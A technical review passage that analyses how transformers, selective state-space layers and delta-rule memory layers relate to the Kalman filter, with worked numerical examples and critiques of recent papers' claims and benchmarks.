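Akram and Vikalo used systems with eight state variables and a single output. At every step, a new random measurement vector plays the role of C, relating the state to the output, and the prompt normally includes this vector. The gain therefore never settles to a constant, so even the exact filter for a known system is not a fixed linear recurrence. The known measurement vectors also fix the coordinates of the state, so they can't be changed by a similarity transform as they usually can.

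The experiments compare methods by the mean squared prediction difference, the average squared difference between two methods' predictions on the same inputs. When one method is the Kalman filter with the true parameters, this difference equals the network's excess error, so it adds no information. It is more useful for finding which imperfect method a network resembles. With all parameters in the prompt and a long context, the transformer's predictions were closest to the Kalman filter's. With short contexts in one family of stable systems, they were closest to those of stochastic gradient descent, here a simple regression that treats the state as constant.

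Akram and Vikalo then withheld parts of the system:

| Withheld from the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Q and R | Very little loss of accuracy |
| A, Q and R, with eight state variables | Most similar to stochastic gradient descent |
| A, Q and R, with two state variables | Approaches the true-parameter Kalman filter |
| All parameters, including the measurement vectors | Error rises sharply |

Akram and Vikalo suggest that the network may infer the missing noise covariances. But it could instead use a gain that suits typical noise levels in the training data. A slightly wrong gain increases prediction error very little, so a small error doesn't show which explanation is correct.

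The network may fail with eight state variables because it has too little data. In one of Akram and Vikalo's two families of systems, A then depends on 29 independent numbers, which the network must infer from at most 40 noisy observations. With two state variables, A depends on only two numbers. Akram and Vikalo compare the network's success in this case to the dual Kalman filter because accuracy improves with context length, but any sensible method of learning the system would show the same trend.

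The result in the last row of the table was unavoidable because each measurement vector is random with mean zero and independent of the past. If the next vector is unknown, the best prediction of the next output is always zero, even with a perfect estimate of the state.

### Nonlinear systems and an unknown turn rate

Akram and Vikalo varied the size of the transformer on a nonlinear system with two state variables. The mean squared difference between a one-layer network's predictions and a particle filter's was 0.99, compared with 0.27 for stochastic gradient descent. With eight layers, the differences were 0.034 and 0.40, and sixteen layers brought the network no closer to the particle filter. The eight-layer network is therefore much closer to the particle filter than to stochastic gradient descent. If the particle filter is nearly optimal, 0.034 is roughly the network's excess error,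 which is still larger than the combined measurement-noise variance of the two outputs, 0.025.

Another experiment simulated a target that turns at an unknown, slowly changing rate while a sensor measures its distance and direction. The transformer had a lower error than both an extended Kalman filter and a particle filter, even though these filters included the turn rate in the state. However, every target started with almost the same position, velocity and turn rate, so the network could have learned the typical path during training.

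The starting position is also very close to the sensor, where small movements change the direction abruptly and the extended filter's linear approximation is poor. Akram and Vikalo's printed formula for the extended filter has a sign error in one derivative of the direction, which would have weakened this baseline if their code contains it too. No network with the same information could be more accurate on average than an exact posterior, so the result mainly shows that the classical filters were far from optimal here.

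### State-space layers on unknown systems

Selective state-space layers, such as Mamba, are a more direct comparison for recurrent networks. They carry a hidden state forward, but their recurrence coefficients vary with the input, so their output can depend on products of observations.

In *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks*, Tang, Ildiz and colleagues (2026) trained a selective state-space network and a transformer on 50-step sequences from 10,000 random systems with five state variables and three outputs. They then tested both networks on 10,000 new systems. They drew the entries of A between −1 and 1, which makes the systems more varied than those of Balim and colleagues. A Kalman filter given the true parameters had the lowest error, and both networks' errors stabilized after a short initial period.

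Tang and colleagues emphasise that the state-space network needed only 662,000 parameters, compared with 3.3 million for the transformer. But the transformer's two layers of width 64 contain only about 100,000 weights. Most of the others are probably in GPT-2's standard vocabulary table, which has 50,257 × 64 = 3.2 million entries and no use in a task without words. If that table is excluded, the state-space network was the larger of the two.

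Their other tests changed the conditions:

| Test | State-space network | Transformer | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| System changes halfway through | Recovers faster, with a lower final error | Recovers more slowly | Keeps the old model, so its error stays high |
| Noise correlated over 15 steps | Beats the filter | Beats the filter | Assumes uncorrelated noise |
| Training on 30 steps, testing on 50 | Error stays fairly stable | Error rises after step 30 | Unaffected |

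The Kalman filter is a weak baseline in the first two tests because it has the wrong model. With correlated noise, an exact filter would include recent noise values in the state. A fair baseline would also refit its model when the system changes.

Balim and colleagues also found that their transformer adapted more slowly after a change than at the start, which they attributed to the data from the old system still in the prompt. A recurrent network can let those data fade. But neither the transformer nor the state-space network saw such changes in training, and a perfect learner for unchanging systems would treat every observation as evidence about the same system. The state-space network's fast recovery therefore suggests that it discounts old evidence, which helps after a change but wastes information when nothing changes.

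Tang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the trained state-space network is than the best network of the same design. The bound contains a term that shrinks only as 1/√(MT), where M is the number of training systems and T is the length of each sequence, although they say that the excess shrinks exponentially with sequence length. Balim and colleagues prove a similar rate for transformers, so the bound does not explain the advantage of state-space layers. Nor does it show that the best network of either design comes close to the Kalman filter. For nonlinear systems, including chaotic ones, Tang and colleagues cite the experiments in *Model-Free Neural Filtering* (2026) as evidence that state-space layers match and sometimes outperform transformers.

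Zhang and Xing trained a single selective layer with 16 hidden units on 100,000 systems with four state variables and two outputs. As the number of training systems grew, its excess error over the sampled Bayesian average fell almost to zero, while a one-layer linear transformer levelled off at a higher error. The selective layer's result is strong evidence for the weakest level of agreement, because the benchmark is also computed without knowledge of the system. The transformer is a poor comparison, since Zhang and Xing describe it as computing a shrunken average of past observations regardless of their order. In the running example, such an average tends to zero as the sequence grows, so it would do no better than the baseline in the last row of the table.

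Zhang and Xing also claim to prove that a selective layer can reproduce the Kalman filter, including its changing gain at start-up. Their proof uses a step counter stored in the hidden state, but they define the layer's coefficients to depend only on the current observation, so the coefficients can't use that counter. They also multiply the old estimate by A − KC instead of A − KCA, which would make the multiplier 0.3 instead of 0.4 in the running example. Their theorem on unknown systems assumes that the network is expressive enough and that training finds the best weights, so it leaves the hardest part of the question open.

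### From matching predictions to a filter

A network can predict almost as well as a Kalman filter without running one. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) describes another method that transformers could use on systems with hidden states. The network stacks the last few observations into one vector, then uses least squares to estimate the matrix that turns each stacked vector into the next. Without noise, this is exact if the stack contains at least as many independent numbers as the state. The method doesn't use noise covariances or a gain. In the running example, after 40 observations, the error of least squares on two past observations is less than 1% higher than a fitted filter's, so prediction error would barely distinguish the two methods.

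Systems with long memory would better separate the Kalman filter from a regression on a few recent observations. For the slowly drifting state from an earlier section, with A = 1, Q = 0.02 and R = 2, the filter's mean squared prediction error is 2.21. A regression on the last two observations can get no lower than about 3.02. A longer window would reduce this error, but the network would have to estimate more weights from the same data.

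Evidence from inside the network is also necessary. The theorem of Sattar and colleagues concerns a single system, for which any similarity transform is acceptable. With many systems, fitting a separate map from the hidden state for each one could supply information that the network lacks. It would be stricter to fit one map on some systems and score it on others. Predictions several steps ahead are good targets for this map because they don't depend on the coordinates of the state. The network should also encode something equivalent to the gain, which an adaptive filter needs for its next update.

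Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, looked for separate mechanisms in transformers trained on interleaved, labelled sequences from noiseless linear systems. They used edge pruning, which removes connections to find those a task needs, and tests outside the training distribution. They found at least two mechanisms. One uses the label to recall a sequence when it resumes, and the other continues the sequence from the previous observation and the context, largely ignoring the label. The ability to continue a resumed sequence appeared much earlier in training than the ability to recall it from its label. Because the systems had no noise, these results do not show how a network would weigh unreliable observations, but a similar analysis could test whether a network has separate mechanisms for learning the system and tracking its state.

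For recurrent networks, the intervention test from the previous section is stricter when the system is unknown, because the rate at which the intervention's effect should fade differs between systems. If an experimenter shifts the encoded state estimate without changing what the network has learned about the system, the effect should shrink at each step to 0.4 of its previous size in the running example, but only to about 0.9 in the slowly drifting system. The same weights would have to produce both rates, depending on the earlier observations.

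## Delta-rule memory layers in language models

Since 2025, several research groups have built Kalman filters into language models. These filters track the model's own memory, a set of associations that each new token only partly reveals.

### A memory in a single matrix

For every token it has read, a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value. To look something up, it computes a query from the current token, compares the query with all the stored keys, and returns a weighted average of their values. The store grows with the length of the text. Linear attention instead adds every pair to a single matrix M of fixed size:

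M(t) = M(t−1) + k(t) v(t)ᵀ

Here k is the key, v is the value (no longer the measurement error), and the answer to a query q is M(t)ᵀ q. If the keys are orthogonal and have length one, looking up a key returns exactly the value stored under it. But writing the same pair twice doubles the stored value, so a value of 4 comes back as 8.

The delta rule avoids this by first reading what the memory already holds under the key and then writing only the difference:

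M(t) = M(t−1) + β(t) k(t) [v(t) − M(t−1)ᵀ k(t)]ᵀ

The write strength β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1, the new value replaces the old one. At β = 0.5, writing the value 4 three times to an initially empty memory gives recalled values of 2, then 3, then 3.5.

Three layers use this rule and differ in how the memory decays before each write. As *KDA+* (2026) defines them, DeltaNet has no decay, Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole memory by a single factor, and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) has a separate factor for each entry, or channel, of the key. Gated DeltaNet and KDA are in commercial use. In *Voltic*, Hejabi, Dehghani and Piray (2026) give the open-weight models Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear as examples.

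### The Kalman filter for a memory

Suppose there is a true map X from keys to values, which changes as the text goes on, and M is an estimate of it. Each token then supplies one noisy measurement of the map:

X(t) = A(t) X(t−1) + disturbance

v(t) = X(t)ᵀ k(t) + error

The disturbance has covariance Q(t) in each column of X, and the error has variance R(t) in each entry of v. The parts of the linear-Gaussian model now have new roles:

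| In the Kalman filter | In the memory layer |
|---|---|
| Hidden state x | Map X from keys to values |
| Measurement matrix C | Key, as a row vector kᵀ |
| Observation y | Value v |
| Posterior mean m | Memory M |
| Innovation | Part of the value that the memory failed to predict |
| Gain | Direction and strength of the write |

*Kalman Delta Networks* (Bui, Huang and Ying, 2026) gives the example of a story in which someone moves from Paris to Rome. The matrix A can weaken the old association with Paris, but only a new observation can establish the one with Rome.

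To derive the update, take one column of X. It is an ordinary hidden state that the key measures through a single number, so the usual equations apply. The prediction step is

M⁻(t) = A(t) M(t−1)

P⁻(t) = A(t) P(t−1) A(t)ᵀ + Q(t)

and the correction, with s for the innovation variance and g for the gain to keep it apart from the key, is

s(t) = k(t)ᵀ P⁻(t) k(t) + R(t)

g(t) = P⁻(t) k(t) / s(t)

M(t) = M⁻(t) + g(t) [v(t) − M⁻(t)ᵀ k(t)]ᵀ

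P(t) = P⁻(t) − s(t) g(t) g(t)ᵀ

All columns have the same key and noise variances, so they share one covariance P and one gain. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes DeltaNet in the same way, as many independent copies of one rule that share a key but each have their own target.

Because the key changes from token to token, the gain generally doesn't converge to a constant value. For fixed keys and noise variances, the memory is still a linear function of the values.

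### Replacing the covariance with a multiple of the identity

Now replace P⁻ with bI, where I is the identity matrix and b a single number. This treats the memory as equally uncertain about every key. The product P⁻k becomes bk, and for a key of length one s becomes b + R. The gain is then

g = β k, with β = b / (b + R)

and the correction turns into the delta rule:

M(t) = (I − β k kᵀ) A M(t−1) + β k vᵀ

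In DeltaNet, A is the identity. In Gated DeltaNet, it is the identity times a single decay factor α, and in KDA it is a diagonal matrix of decay factors. These layers drop the covariance recursion and use a small trained function to predict β from the current token's representation, rather than computing it from b and R.

The running example fits this form exactly. Its state is a memory with one key and one value, and once the filter settles, it is a Gated DeltaNet with α = 0.8 and β = 0.5.

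The layers that can be derived from the Kalman filter depend on which covariance one replaces. *Gated KalmaNet* (Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) sets the posterior covariance from the previous step to the identity and then applies the prediction step. This gives DeltaNet, with β = 1/(1 + R), and Gated DeltaNet. For KDA, the separate decay factors would make the predicted variances unequal, and the gain would no longer point along the key. Peng and colleagues avoid this by assigning one decay factor to each value column, but KDA decays the key channels. *Memory by Design* (Dowling, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) instead resets the predicted covariance, as Bui and colleagues do, which gives all three layers.

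The fixed covariance is exactly right for some systems. In DeltaNet with b = 1, a write lowers the variance along its key from 1 to 1 − β. The variance returns to 1 at the next step only if the true map drifts along the key just written, with variance β, and stays still in every other direction. DeltaNet is therefore an exact Kalman filter for a memory in which each fact returns to its earlier uncertainty as soon as it is recorded. Gated DeltaNet and KDA are exact for similar systems with decay, as long as β is below 1.

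### A key that repeats

A fixed covariance does not reflect earlier writes to the same key. Suppose a memory has two key channels, the true map never changes, the starting covariance is the identity, R = 1, and the key (1, 0) arrives repeatedly with noisy values. The exact Kalman gain along the key is 1/2 at the first write, 1/3 at the second and 1/4 at the third. A delta rule with β = 0.5 has a gain of 1/2 at every write.

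| Writes so far | Exact gain | Exact error variance | Fixed gain | Its error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.344 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.5 | 0.333 |

The exact filter averages all the values, while the fixed rule relies mostly on the last few. The fixed rule's error variance therefore never falls below 0.333, however often the fact recurs. But the fixed rule does better when the fact changes. After ten writes of an old value, one write of a new value moves its recall halfway to the new value, while the exact filter for an unchanging map moves about 8% of the way. A filter with the right Q would balance averaging out noise against adapting to change. If the association drifted with variance 0.5 between writes, the exact gain for this key would stay at 0.5.

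Tracking the covariance also changes the direction of a write. After three writes at (1, 0), the covariance has 0.25 and 1 on its diagonal. Suppose the next key is (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps the first. The exact gain is then (0.087, 0.462), compared with (0.3, 0.4) for the fixed rule. If the memory's prediction for the new key is off by 1, the exact filter changes the recall of the new key by 0.42 and that of the old key by 0.09. The fixed rule changes them by 0.5 and 0.3, so it damages the old association more than three times as much. Dowling and colleagues call the ratio of the old key's change to the new key's change "confusion". It is 0.21 for the exact filter and 0.6 for the fixed rule, where it always equals the overlap between the keys.

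### Keeping the whole covariance

In language models, a typical memory has 128 key channels and 128 value channels, so it stores 16,384 numbers. The full covariance adds another matrix of the same size. A bigger obstacle is that training at scale requires processing many tokens at once, and the way each covariance depends on the previous one makes this hard. Dowling and colleagues keep the full covariance despite both problems.

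Peng and colleagues make the problem parallel by assuming that the true map never changes, so that A is the identity and Q is zero. Precision then simply adds up, and the posterior mean is the solution of a ridge regression, which fits M to all past pairs with a penalty λ on its size. Their layer, Gated KalmaNet, keeps two running sums, H of k kᵀ and U of k vᵀ, and answers a query with

Uᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ q

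It approximates (H + λI)⁻¹ q with Chebyshev iteration, a fast form of gradient descent. The compute for each step grows with the square of the number of key channels.

Peng and colleagues say that the layer computes the exact Kalman gain, but the trained version differs from the filter for an unchanging map in three ways. First, it multiplies both sums by a factor γ at each step so that old text fades. In filter terms, this divides every variance by γ between observations, so the gain for a repeating key levels off near 1 − γ instead of falling to zero. Second, the penalty λ grows in proportion to H, which keeps the calculation stable in low-precision arithmetic, whereas a Bayesian prior can't become stronger as data arrive. Third, the layer blends the solved query with the original one. If it used only the original query, it would be linear attention with decay.

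Peng and colleagues trained models with 2.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. On ten short tasks, Gated KalmaNet averaged 58.9, compared with 57.0 for Gated DeltaNet and 63.9 for a transformer. It ran about as fast as Gated DeltaNet with a memory of the same size. After further training on 25 billion tokens of long documents, it was at least 10% better, in relative terms, than the other fixed-memory layers at answering questions from texts of up to 128,000 tokens. But on synthetic tests of verbatim recall, it was competitive only up to 4,000 tokens. Peng and colleagues suggest that training on natural text did not help it choose what to keep from random strings.

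A follow-up, *Priming* (2026), adds an input gate that scales each token's contribution to both sums. The gate acts as 1/R, so the layer can treat some observations as more reliable than others. Peng and colleagues report that the gate consistently improved performance on long texts.

### One number per channel

Keeping only the diagonal of the matrix takes less computation. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (Tumma, Loo and Rus, 2026) starts from the same regression and proves that linear attention and DeltaNet give identical outputs when both correct for the full matrix of past keys. Linear attention applies the correction to the query, as in Gated KalmaNet, and DeltaNet applies it to the write. With only the diagonal, the outputs differ, and correcting the write worked better in the paper's tests.

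Their layer keeps a fading sum of squared keys for each channel and writes less strongly to channels with a large sum. To keep training stable, they limit the correction to between 1/x and x. With x = 1.5, the value in their illustration, a channel's gain can fall by a factor of at most 2.25, however often a key repeats. The overall write strength, β, still comes from the trained function of the current token rather than from uncertainty, so the layer mainly borrows the relative size of the gain in different channels from the Kalman filter.

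The correction slowed training by about 10%. Tumma and colleagues trained models with 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens and models with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. At the larger size, the correction raised average accuracy on commonsense questions from 55.4% to 56.4% for Gated DeltaNet and from 55.4% to 56.6% for KDA. Average accuracy at retrieving facts from the prompt rose from 33.9% to 35.0% for Gated DeltaNet and from 34.6% to 34.9% for KDA, although KDA's accuracy fell on two of the five retrieval tests.

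Kalman Delta Networks go further and derive the write strength from a tracked variance and a measurement variance. In the diagonal version, each key channel i has its own variance pᵢ. The layer computes the gain from the predicted variances as the exact filter would, then updates each channel separately:

1/pᵢ = 1/pᵢ⁻ + μ kᵢ² / R

With μ = 1, this is the best diagonal approximation to the exact posterior by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. But it works poorly when a key spreads over many channels. For example, with 128 channels, a starting variance of 1 in each, R = 1, and a unit-length key whose entries all have the same size, one write should reduce the variance along the key from 1 to 0.5. The diagonal version reduces it only to 0.992, because each channel receives 1/128 of the evidence. If the key repeats, the diagonal version's gain is 0.498, almost unchanged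 from 0.5 on the first write, while the exact gain is 0.333.

Bui and colleagues found this problem in trained models. With μ = 1, the average write removed 94% of the difference between the new value and the stored one, so most writes nearly overwrote the old association. They therefore set μ to the number of channels, which reduced the average to 83%. That setting gives the right variance of 0.5 in this example, but it lowers the variance of every channel to 0.5, so the first write to an orthogonal key that also spreads evenly over the channels has a strength of 1/3 instead of 1/2, although the memory holds no information about that key.

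An even simpler version, Isotropic KDN, keeps one variance for the whole memory. With the setting used in all the reported runs, the variance update is 1/b = 1/b⁻ + 1/R, the same as for the single-number state in the running example. Every write counts as evidence about every key, so this version can't distinguish a fact that the text has repeated ten times from one that is new.

The diagonal version stores only 128 extra numbers per memory, and the isotropic version stores only one. A parallel scan like the one in Kalman Linear Attention computes the variances. In speed tests, the isotropic version was about as fast as KDA and the diagonal version somewhat slower.

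### Results at 750 million and 1.3 billion parameters

Bui and colleagues compared models with matched parameter counts, training the smaller ones on 50 billion tokens and the larger ones on 100 billion. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and lower is better. The synthetic retrieval score is the average over 14 tests in which the model must find a fact hidden in up to 8,000 tokens of other text.

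| Measure | KDA | Isotropic KDN | Diagonal KDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **750 million parameters** | | | |
| WikiText perplexity | 18.85 | 18.42 | 18.64 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.15 |
| Average accuracy, six tasks | 53.87 | 54.41 | 54.97 |
| Synthetic retrieval | 62.1 | 62.4 | 70.3 |
| **1.3 billion parameters** | | | |
| WikiText perplexity | 15.40 | 15.30 | 15.04 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 10.09 | 9.98 | 9.75 |
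| Average accuracy, six tasks | 60.28 | 60.35 | 60.45 |
| Synthetic retrieval | 64.3 | 68.7 | 76.5 |
| Retrieval from real documents | 33.76 | 33.40 | 34.86 |

Diagonal KDN beat KDA on every measure, but only slightly in language modelling. At the larger size, its WikiText perplexity was 2.3% lower and its average accuracy was 0.17 points higher, compared with a 1.1-point accuracy advantage at the smaller size. These comparisons have no error bars. When only μ was changed, the smaller KDN model's WikiText perplexity ranged from 18.51 to 18.97, a wider range than the gap between that model and KDA.

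The isotropic version has no information about individual associations, yet it had the best WikiText perplexity at the smaller size. This also makes it hard to attribute the language-modelling gains to better information about those associations. The isotropic version's advantage over KDA may come from a write strength that depends on the history of the text, or simply from parameterising that strength differently. Learning the noise variances also made little difference. With μ = 1 at the smaller size, average accuracy was 54.12 when the model learned both Q and R, and 53.87 when both were fixed.

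Knowing which associations are well supported should help most in retrieval, and Diagonal KDN clearly beat the isotropic version there at both sizes. Its lead over KDA at the larger size is less reliable than it looks, because about 60% of the gap comes from two of the 14 tests, the easiest kind of search at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The larger KDA model scored 67% and 30% on these, while the smaller one scored 99% and 83%, so the larger KDA run may have been a poor one. Without these two tests, Diagonal KDN still leads KDA by 72.6 to 67.0, but the isotropic version falls below KDA.

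Bui and colleagues also trained versions of the larger models in which every other layer uses ordinary attention over the last 2,000 tokens. In these versions, the difference in WikiText perplexity almost disappeared (15.08 for KDA and 15.10 for Diagonal KDN). Diagonal KDN's lead in average accuracy stayed at 0.17 points, and its lead in LAMBADA perplexity grew from 0.34 to 0.40.

### What a better score shows

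These results support using the Kalman filter to guide the design of delta-rule layers. The derivation shows that these layers leave out a quantity, and that its absence should cause overwriting and interference. It also suggests ways to restore the quantity. Three groups restored it using different approximations, and each reported better average scores than those of the layers it started from.

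The scores don't show that accurate uncertainty caused the improvements. Of the three models, Gated KalmaNet keeps the fullest record of past keys but was the weakest on long synthetic retrieval, though it also differed in its training and in assuming an unchanging map. In Kalman Delta Networks, the setting that theory recommends, μ = 1, had a worse LAMBADA perplexity than KDA (15.51 against 15.06). The version that took the lead used a correction that makes the layer overconfident about some new keys.

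Retrieval can also improve without any change to the update rule. *SWGDN* (Song, 2026) keeps the delta-rule update of a related layer, GDN2, and changes only how the model forms its keys and values, using attention over the last four tokens. In models with 340 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on synthetic retrieval from 35.0% to 44.9%. The gain is about as large as those from Diagonal KDN, even though no part of the layer tracks uncertainty.

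The correspondence between delta-rule layers and the Kalman filter does not establish that DeltaNet or KDA, trained without a covariance, already performs Bayesian inference. Hejabi and colleagues describe the correspondence as "one of form": β occupies the place of the gain, but a filter computes its gain from accumulated uncertainty, while training sets β to improve predictions. The improvements from adding a covariance are, if anything, weak evidence against the idea that KDA already performs Bayesian inference, since a covariance should not have helped if KDA already computed the right gains.

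In a deep network, β could fall when a key repeats, because the representation of the current token already contains information from earlier tokens. If all keys were either identical or orthogonal, a well-chosen β would be enough to match the exact filter for an unchanging map, because the exact gain would always point along the key. One could test whether β behaves this way by repeating a key with noisy values, measuring whether β falls at the filter's rate, and checking that it stays high for a new key.

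Accuracy on memory tasks is a poor substitute for such a test. Hejabi and colleagues trained two-layer models to recall values shown three times each. In one version, a quarter of the displayed values were wrong. Repeating the latest value would be right 75% of the time, and taking the majority would be right about 89% of the time. KDA reached 84%, so it must have combined evidence from several displays, but it could have done so without reducing its gain. With non-overlapping keys and a fixed β of 0.3, the three values have weights of 0.147, 0.21 and 0.3, so any two that agree outweigh the third.

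In another version, the true values could also change between displays. One of the filter-based layers that Hejabi and colleagues propose scored highest among the models, at 72.9%, and KDA scored 70.9%. Repeating the latest value would again have scored 75%, better than either, so this version can't show that a model weighs evidence well.

A layer that carries a covariance may still not have a meaningful posterior. Dowling and colleagues stress that their probabilistic model describes an auxiliary memory and doesn't give a distribution for the text. Training fits the keys, values and noise variances together, and the output uses only the mean. Scaling all the variances by the same factor leaves the gains unchanged, so the training loss can determine at most their ratios. If the ratios are right, squared innovations should on average be proportional to s(t), the layer's innovation variance.

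The model also assumes that measurement errors are independent across tokens. Delta-rule layers commonly mix each value with those of the three tokens before it, so neighbouring values share much of their content and probably much of their error. A filter that treats them as independent will count the same evidence more than once.

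## Layers that carry a running precision

Kalman Delta Networks add a variance to a delta-rule memory. State-space layers such as S4 and Mamba also have no measure of uncertainty for their hidden state. Shaj and colleagues propose Kalman Linear Attention, a layer that adds this measure.

### Tokens as controls

S4, the layer on which Mamba builds, starts from an equation in continuous time, h′ = ah + bu, where u is the input and h is one entry of the hidden state. Over steps of length Δ, this becomes

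h(t) = e^(aΔ) h(t−1) + (e^(aΔ) − 1)(b/a) u(t)

Training sets a, b and Δ, which stay the same for every token. S4 is therefore a linear recurrent network, and its output is a fixed weighted sum of past inputs. In this equation, the token is a control that adds a known amount to the state. If the value 3 arrives twice, it adds the same amount both times. If the two values are noisy observations instead, the second may barely change the estimate, but it makes the estimate more certain, which reduces the weight of the next observation.

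Gu and Dao designed Mamba for tasks that fixed weights cannot solve, such as copying the meaningful tokens from a sequence with filler at random positions. Mamba computes Δ, b and the output weights from the current token. In the simplest case, a = −1, b = 1 and Δ = log(1 + eᶻ), where z is a linear function of the token. Then e^(−Δ) = 1/(1 + eᶻ), and the recurrence becomes

h(t) = (1 − g) h(t−1) + g u(t), with g = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

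This has the same form as the Kalman filter with A = 1 and C = 1, with the gate g in place of the gain. The gate can be small for an unreliable token and zero for filler. In the running example, a more general Mamba channel can also handle a missing reading exactly by switching its decay from 0.4 to 0.8 and setting its input weight to zero.

However, the gate does not depend on how much evidence has already arrived. For the slowly drifting state from earlier sections, with A = 1, Q = 0.02 and R = 2, the settled gain is 0.095. After 100 filler tokens, the variance before the next reading has grown from 0.21 to 2.21, so the right gain is 0.525. A gate computed from the current token alone would still be 0.095, leaving an error variance of 1.83 instead of 1.05 after the reading.

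Full Mamba networks are less limited than this. A short convolution before the recurrence lets the gate depend on the last four tokens, though that is too few to distinguish a gap of four tokens from a gap of 100. A lower layer could also keep a running count of the evidence for a higher layer to use in its gates.

Dowling and colleagues describe a model in which the optimal weight depends only on the current token. Each token provides a noisy reading of a new amount to add to the memory, but no information about what the memory already holds. If the amount has prior variance s, its best estimate is the reading times s/(s + R). Summing these estimates with decay gives the update of Mamba-2, Mamba's successor. Mamba-2 is therefore also an exact filter, but for a system in which new observations cannot correct old estimates.

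### A precision for every channel

Kalman Linear Attention treats each channel of the memory as a separate system with a single-number state:

x(t) = A x(t−1) + disturbance of variance Q

y(t) = C(t) x(t) + error of variance R(t)

Each token supplies the value y, the key C and the error variance R. A and Q are learned during training and are the same for every token. They come from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random motion that keeps returning towards zero, so Q equals (1 − A²) times the state's long-run variance, as in the running example. Shaj and colleagues found that they could stack 24 layers with this process, but that stacks without it were unstable in training.

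Let λ be the posterior precision and φ(t) = C(t)²/R(t) the precision that the current token adds. Prediction turns λ(t−1) into λ(t−1)/(A² + Qλ(t−1)), and the correction adds φ(t). Over a common denominator, this is

λ(t) = [(1 + Qφ(t)) λ(t−1) + A²φ(t)] / [Qλ(t−1) + A²]

The new precision is a ratio of two linear functions of the old one, which mathematicians call a Möbius transformation.

The layer also tracks η = λm, the posterior mean multiplied by its precision:

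η(t) = f(t) η(t−1) + C(t) y(t)/R(t), with f(t) = A/(A² + Qλ(t−1))

Dividing η by λ gives the mean, so the gain is C(t)/(R(t)λ(t)). Unlike Mamba's gate, this gain falls as evidence accumulates and rises again during a gap in observations.

For the running example, φ = 0.5 and the precision update is (1.68λ + 0.32)/(1.36λ + 0.64). The observations 3, 1 and 4 give:

| Observation | Precision λ | Forget gate f | η | Estimate η/λ |
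|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.765 | n/a | 1.500 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 0.955 | 0.476 | 1.214 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.413 | 2.501 | 2.52 |

The ordinary form of the filter gave these same estimates. If the second token had been filler, with φ = 0, the precision would have fallen to 0.455 after it, and the gain for the third observation would have been 0.580 instead of 0.504.

The filtering in Kalman Linear Attention, which the paper describes as "exact", is exact only for a model in which the memory slots are independent and separately measured. Each channel has 16 slots by default, and Shaj and colleagues use the same value to update every slot, as if it were a separate measurement of that slot alone. A delta-rule layer compares the value with the combined prediction of all the slots. Suppose two empty slots both have a key of 1, and a noiseless value of 4 arrives. Kalman Linear Attention stores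 about 4 in each, so reading both and adding them gives about 8. The delta rule, with the key scaled to length one, would return 4.

### Running the recursion in parallel

Each precision depends on the previous one, so the recursion appears to need one step per token. The ratio form avoids this. If λ is the ratio of two numbers, the update multiplies that pair of numbers by the matrix

M(t) = [ 1 + Qφ(t), A²φ(t) ; Q, A² ]

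where the semicolon separates the rows. Two updates in a row amount to multiplying by the product of their matrices. In the running example, every M is [1.68, 0.32; 1.36, 0.64], and its square is [3.258, 0.742; 3.155, 0.845]. Applying the square to the first precision, 0.765, gives 0.993, the third precision in the table, without calculating the second. The eigenvalues of M are 2 and 0.32. Their ratio, 0.16, is the factor by which the covariance recursion approached its limit in the earlier hand calculation.

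Matrix products can be grouped in any way, so a computer can multiply neighbouring pairs simultaneously, then pairs of the results, and so on. This method, called a parallel scan, needs a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length. The precisions determine the gates f(t), and a second scan then calculates η. Mamba uses the same kind of scan. Shaj and colleagues credit Särkkä and García-Fernández (2020), whose method uses five quantities per step instead of a two-by-two matrix, with parallelising the Kalman filter. On 2,048 tokens, Shaj and colleagues' fastest implementation ran about 350 times faster than a step-by-step filter, which ran out of memory at 4,096.

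The precision update is nonlinear only because of Q. With Q = 0, the update is λ(t) = λ(t−1)/A² + φ(t), and the forget gate is constant at 1/A. Both recursions are then linear, though the estimate is still the ratio of their results. If C and R are also constant, each recursion reduces to a convolution.

Removing Q also removes the upper limit on the precision. With A = 0.8, the precision grows by at least 56% at every step, and after about 200 tokens it exceeds the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

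### Composing permutations

Suppose a text describes a series of rearrangements of five balls in a row. To find where each ball ends up, one must apply the rearrangements in order, and the first matters as much as the last. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses this kind of problem to test whether a network can keep track of a changing situation. Its main task, A₅, uses the 60 rearrangements that consist of an even number of swaps. At each step, the network must output the combined effect of all rearrangements so far.

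Merrill and colleagues prove that S4 and Mamba, like transformers, can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size whose gates can count their inputs. The proof writes each hidden state as a sum over past tokens, each multiplied by all the transitions after it. In S4 the transitions multiply to powers of one fixed matrix, and in Mamba to products of diagonal matrices, which amount to products of ordinary numbers. Such circuits can calculate both. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is correct, A₅ lies outside TC⁰, so no S4 or Mamba network with a fixed number of layers could solve it at every length.

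In their experiments on tracking permutations, S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew. A single layer was enough for an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network, and also for a linear one with a full transition matrix computed from each token. A linear recurrence can therefore track permutations if each token determines the transition matrix and the order in which the matrices are multiplied matters.

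Shaj and colleagues report that Kalman Linear Attention solved A₅ with one or two layers, and that the number of layers needed did not grow with sequence length. They took the results for the other networks from Merrill and colleagues. They counted a task as solved if at least one of five training runs reached 90% accuracy, so the experiment shows that training can find a solution, but not that it does so reliably.

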